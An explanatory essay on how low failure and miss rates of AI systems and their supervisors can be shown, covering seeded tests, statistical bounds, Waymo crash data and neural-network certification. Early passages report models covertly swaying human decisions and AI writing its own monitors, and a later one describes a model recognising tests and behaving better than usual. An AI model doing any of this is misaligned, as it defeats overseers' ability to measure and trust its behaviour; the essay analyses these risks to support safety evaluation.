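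Oversight of AI systems might be unreliable even if oversight of employees were reliable. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI can produce more work than people can review, and that all copies of a model may share a fault. If reviewers can check 1,000 code changes a week and AI agents submit 10,000, then 9,000 go unchecked, and the miss rate is about 90% even if the reviewers make no mistakes. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. AI systems may also write the monitoring software that later supervises them, so a fault in one model could weaken the checks on its successors.

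Google DeepMind listed several of these weaknesses itself, and it is unclear whether the company used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. Barrett and colleagues praise the company for publishing such an explicit argument. They claim only that the argument fails to rule out severe harm, not that such harm is likely. They consider the test results moderate evidence that the model lacked the highest level of stealth on those tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use.

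Both companies' arguments rely partly on their models being bad at acting covertly. A model that can't carry out a dangerous action poses no risk from that action even if nobody is watching, but a lack of stealth helps only if a supervisor is watching and would react in time. Anthropic's report describes its internal monitoring in detail, whereas Google DeepMind's safety case doesn't specify the oversight. Barrett and colleagues suggest restricting the claim to an environment with specified oversight and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is missing.

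## How a low failure rate can be shown

A limit on the miss rate is useful only if someone can find out whether a supervisor meets it. Ordinary work seldom provides enough evidence, because real mistakes may be rare and nobody knows about the ones that every check missed. A seeded test avoids both problems, because the tester plants mistakes and counts how many the supervisor catches. The planted mistakes can also keep human reviewers attentive.

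### The 3/N bound

A supervisor who catches every planted mistake may still have a miss rate well above zero. With a miss rate of 1%, for example, a supervisor has a 37% chance of catching 100 planted mistakes in a row. In general, a supervisor with miss rate m catches N independent planted mistakes with probability (1 − m)^N. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

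(1 − m)^N = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/N

To support a claim that its miss rate is below 1%, a supervisor has to catch every one of about 300 planted mistakes. For a miss rate below 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. If the supervisor misses any, the test has to be larger.

| Planted mistakes missed | 95% upper bound | Planted mistakes needed for 1% | Planted mistakes needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300 | 3,000 |
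| 1 | 4.7/N | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The tester has to fix N and the permitted number of misses in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding planted mistakes until the result happened to look good enough.

Good supervisors often fail a small test. A supervisor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of catching all 300 planted mistakes. The same supervisor would have a 57% chance of passing the test with 1,050 planted mistakes and five permitted misses.

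The bound also applies to the system's own mistake rate p, and testing p and m separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If 300,000 decisions contain no harmful mistake, p is probably below 1 in 100,000. If the supervisor also catches all 3,000 planted mistakes, m is probably below 1 in 1,000. Together, these results show with at least 90% confidence that the rate of missed mistakes is below 1 in 100 million. Showing this directly would take hundreds of millions of decisions. The method is valid only if the planted mistakes are as hard to catch as the system's own.

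### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For a limit of 1 in 1 billion, the formula requires 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of operation, as with the aviation figure for catastrophic failure conditions, one machine would need about 340,000 years to complete them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA consider a stricter case, in which the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

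Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

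Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

Judging by the test alone, a system that has run for some time without a failure has a 50% chance of running for as long again without one. A tester who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to be confident of a million must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

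Faster testing helps in some cases, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, but then the simulator and the program that judges the answers become the main sources of doubt. However many tests the system passes, they give no evidence about failures that the simulator can't produce or the judging program can't recognise.

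According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What driving records can show

It is difficult to show that a system is even as safe as human drivers, whose failure rate is much higher than one in a billion per hour. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock use a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

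Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the smaller figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. Tucson.com's *Data* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Leaving out this crash because the Waymo was hit from behind would be unfair unless the human figure also left out similar crashes.

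More frequent harms are easier to measure. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but weaker evidence about deaths, because the cars could have a rare type of crash that is unusually deadly.

### Estimating mistakes that nobody reported

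Waymo can count its crashes, but many other mistakes, such as a wrong benefit payment or a subtle error in a report, may never be noticed. If two reviewers independently check the same work, their findings can be used to estimate how many mistakes they both missed.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 mistakes, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 mistakes. If they also found half of all the mistakes, and they found 30, there must be 60 in total:

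estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different mistakes, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. By the same estimate, the first reviewer missed a third of the mistakes and the second missed half. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 50 to 70.

The estimate is too low if the work contains mistakes that neither reviewer can recognise. Suppose there are 20 such mistakes in addition to the original 60. The reviewers still find 40 and 30 mistakes, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 80, and 30 mistakes remain unseen instead of 10. The reviewers can't detect this error from their results, which are the same with or without the extra 20 mistakes.

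Differences in how hard mistakes are to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of 50 easy mistakes and 20% of 50 hard ones. Each then finds 50 mistakes, with an average overlap of 34, so the estimated total is about 74 instead of 100.

It is therefore better to choose reviewers who work differently, such as a person and an AI system, and to keep each from seeing the other's findings. But they shouldn't divide the work. If one concentrates on the figures and the other on the text, they will find few of the same mistakes and the estimate will be too high.

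### What breaks the inference

A seeded test measures the miss rate for planted mistakes, which may differ from real ones. Even a supervisor who catches 3,000 planted mistakes may miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. The planted mistakes also need to be varied. If the tester produced all 3,000 by changing names and figures in 30 examples, the supervisor may catch or miss all the variations of an example together. The bound on the miss rate is then closer to 3/30, or 10%.

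Human supervisors may check more carefully when they know about the test. Planting mistakes also makes them more common, which itself improves detection, so a test in which half the cases are wrong can greatly understate the miss rate in ordinary work. Planting one mistake per 1,000 decisions would be more realistic, but 300 planted mistakes would then require 300,000 reviews, or 1,250 hours at 15 seconds each. An organisation could instead plant mistakes at a higher rate permanently, so that the supervisor always works under the same conditions as in the test.

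An AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. If it recognises 95% of 3,000 tests, only 150 of the results are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%. The tester usually doesn't know which 150 they are. Cases taken from real work are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

Updates limit what even an honest and representative test can show. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives much confidence that it hasn't. If a system makes a million decisions between weekly updates, counting mistakes alone can't show that any one version's mistake rate is below about 3 in a million. Combining the results of several versions requires assuming that none of the updates made the system worse.

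The way people use a system can change too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was relatively small. A good average over several cities is therefore imperfect evidence about the next one. New types of road can also cause trouble. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars deal with construction sites. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

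The 3/N bound assumes that inputs are chosen at random, which opponents don't do. A supervisor that misses 1 in 100,000 types of fraud has a 97% chance of catching all 3,000 planted frauds of randomly chosen types, but a fraudster needs only one type that it misses. Paying a team to search for such gaps is a better test, but if the team finds nothing, there is no formula for how much safer that shows the supervisor to be.

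### A certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose a procedure for certifying that a neural network's failure rate is below a stated limit. The procedure separates choosing the limit from testing whether the network meets it.

In the first stage, a public authority fixes the tolerated failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs to which it applies, ε. The developer helps define the range. Levy and Perl regard the choice of δ as a value judgement that engineers can't settle by calculation, and they don't want developers to certify themselves against a figure they chose themselves. They report that no major jurisdiction has yet fixed such figures for high-risk AI.

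In the second stage, the developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the network's outputs:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian.
2. Create random variations within ε, for example by adding glare or noise, and record the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each.
3. Test whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the fitted curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.
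4. Repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The fitted curve can be used to estimate failure rates too low to count, but the estimate is accurate only if the curve is. A score with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand scores will almost certainly contain none that extreme, so it can't show whether the curve is accurate that far out. Levy and Perl cite a test on language models in which the method estimated a robustness of 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

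The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin of t at confidence 1 − α requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

inputs. For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, n is about 23,000, which is feasible. For one in a billion, the limit in their example, it is about 2.3 × 10^18. A computer that tested a million pictures a second would need some 73,000 years. Simply counting failures and finding none would take 4.6 billion pictures at the same confidence, which is still a lot but only a tiny fraction of that number.

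The certificate covers only random variations, not deliberate attacks, and it no longer holds if the network changes or receives inputs outside ε. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a small region of inputs where the network fails catastrophically. When language models are tested on inputs with random typing errors, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee.

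The tools are also limited because they start from inputs the network already classifies correctly and measure how easily a disturbance makes it classify them wrongly. If the network never recognised a wheelchair user, the tools would not count this as a failure, although any amateur could see the mistake. The paper illustrates the procedure with an emergency braking system but reports no measured failure rate for it.

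The first stage is useful even if the second uses a different test, because anyone who can repeat the test can challenge a certificate that refers to a published limit. For limits around 1% or 0.1%, seeded tests and ordinary counting could provide the evidence.

### Safety without a measured rate

For much stricter limits, most of the confidence has to come from something other than counting. One option is to rely on good development practice, as aviation authorities did for software because they had no trustworthy way to estimate its failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of the assurance needed. If a method has produced n sufficiently safe systems in n attempts, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves an 8% chance that the next system isn't safe enough.

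Safety engineers prefer not to rely on a single system having a very low failure rate. Past British nuclear guidance, for example, didn't allow operators to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from a separate protection system. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a rate of 1 in 10,000. Two such systems would fail together only once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent, but testing that directly would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. The case for independence has to come from the design, for example from using different sensors and a much simpler second system.

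Limits on what a system may do can also be easier to verify than the system itself. Suppose a fixed program blocks every payment above €10,000 that an AI agent tries to make. Nobody can test the agent in every situation, but the program may be only a few lines long, so engineers can check every line or prove that it works. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are feasible only if designers build the system with them in mind.

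A proof supports a different claim than a test does. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the probability that a program has no faults from the rate at which a faulty one fails. If there is a 99.9% chance that the payment limit has no faults, the chance that a fault ever lets a large payment through is at most 0.1%, however many payments the agent attempts. No feasible amount of testing could show that. However, a proof covers only a formal description of the program. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

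A safety case can combine tests, limits and design in one argument. Waymo, for example, uses one to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, then checks that judgement against crash data. But a safety case can't make up for missing evidence. A small chance that the argument is wrong can matter far more than the very low failure rate it supports. In the same way, a possible blind spot can matter more than a supervisor's measured miss rate.

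Staged deployment means starting with limited use and expanding it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could be held to less strict requirements early in operation if society openly accepts the risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that change as driverless cars develop. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that early release might save lives overall by helping the cars improve faster, but that a public backlash against early crashes could stop the industry.

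Deploying a system in stages means that the first failure can happen while the stakes are low, and people can stop and investigate before many copies repeat it. Staging doesn't by itself make a first failure less likely. Under the t/(t + s) rule, a system that has made a million good decisions has a 50% chance of failing during the next million, whether it makes them in one stage or in a hundred. Staging works for payments and taxis, but if the first failure could be an irreversible catastrophe, a good record is not a sufficient reason to remove the limits on what the system can do.
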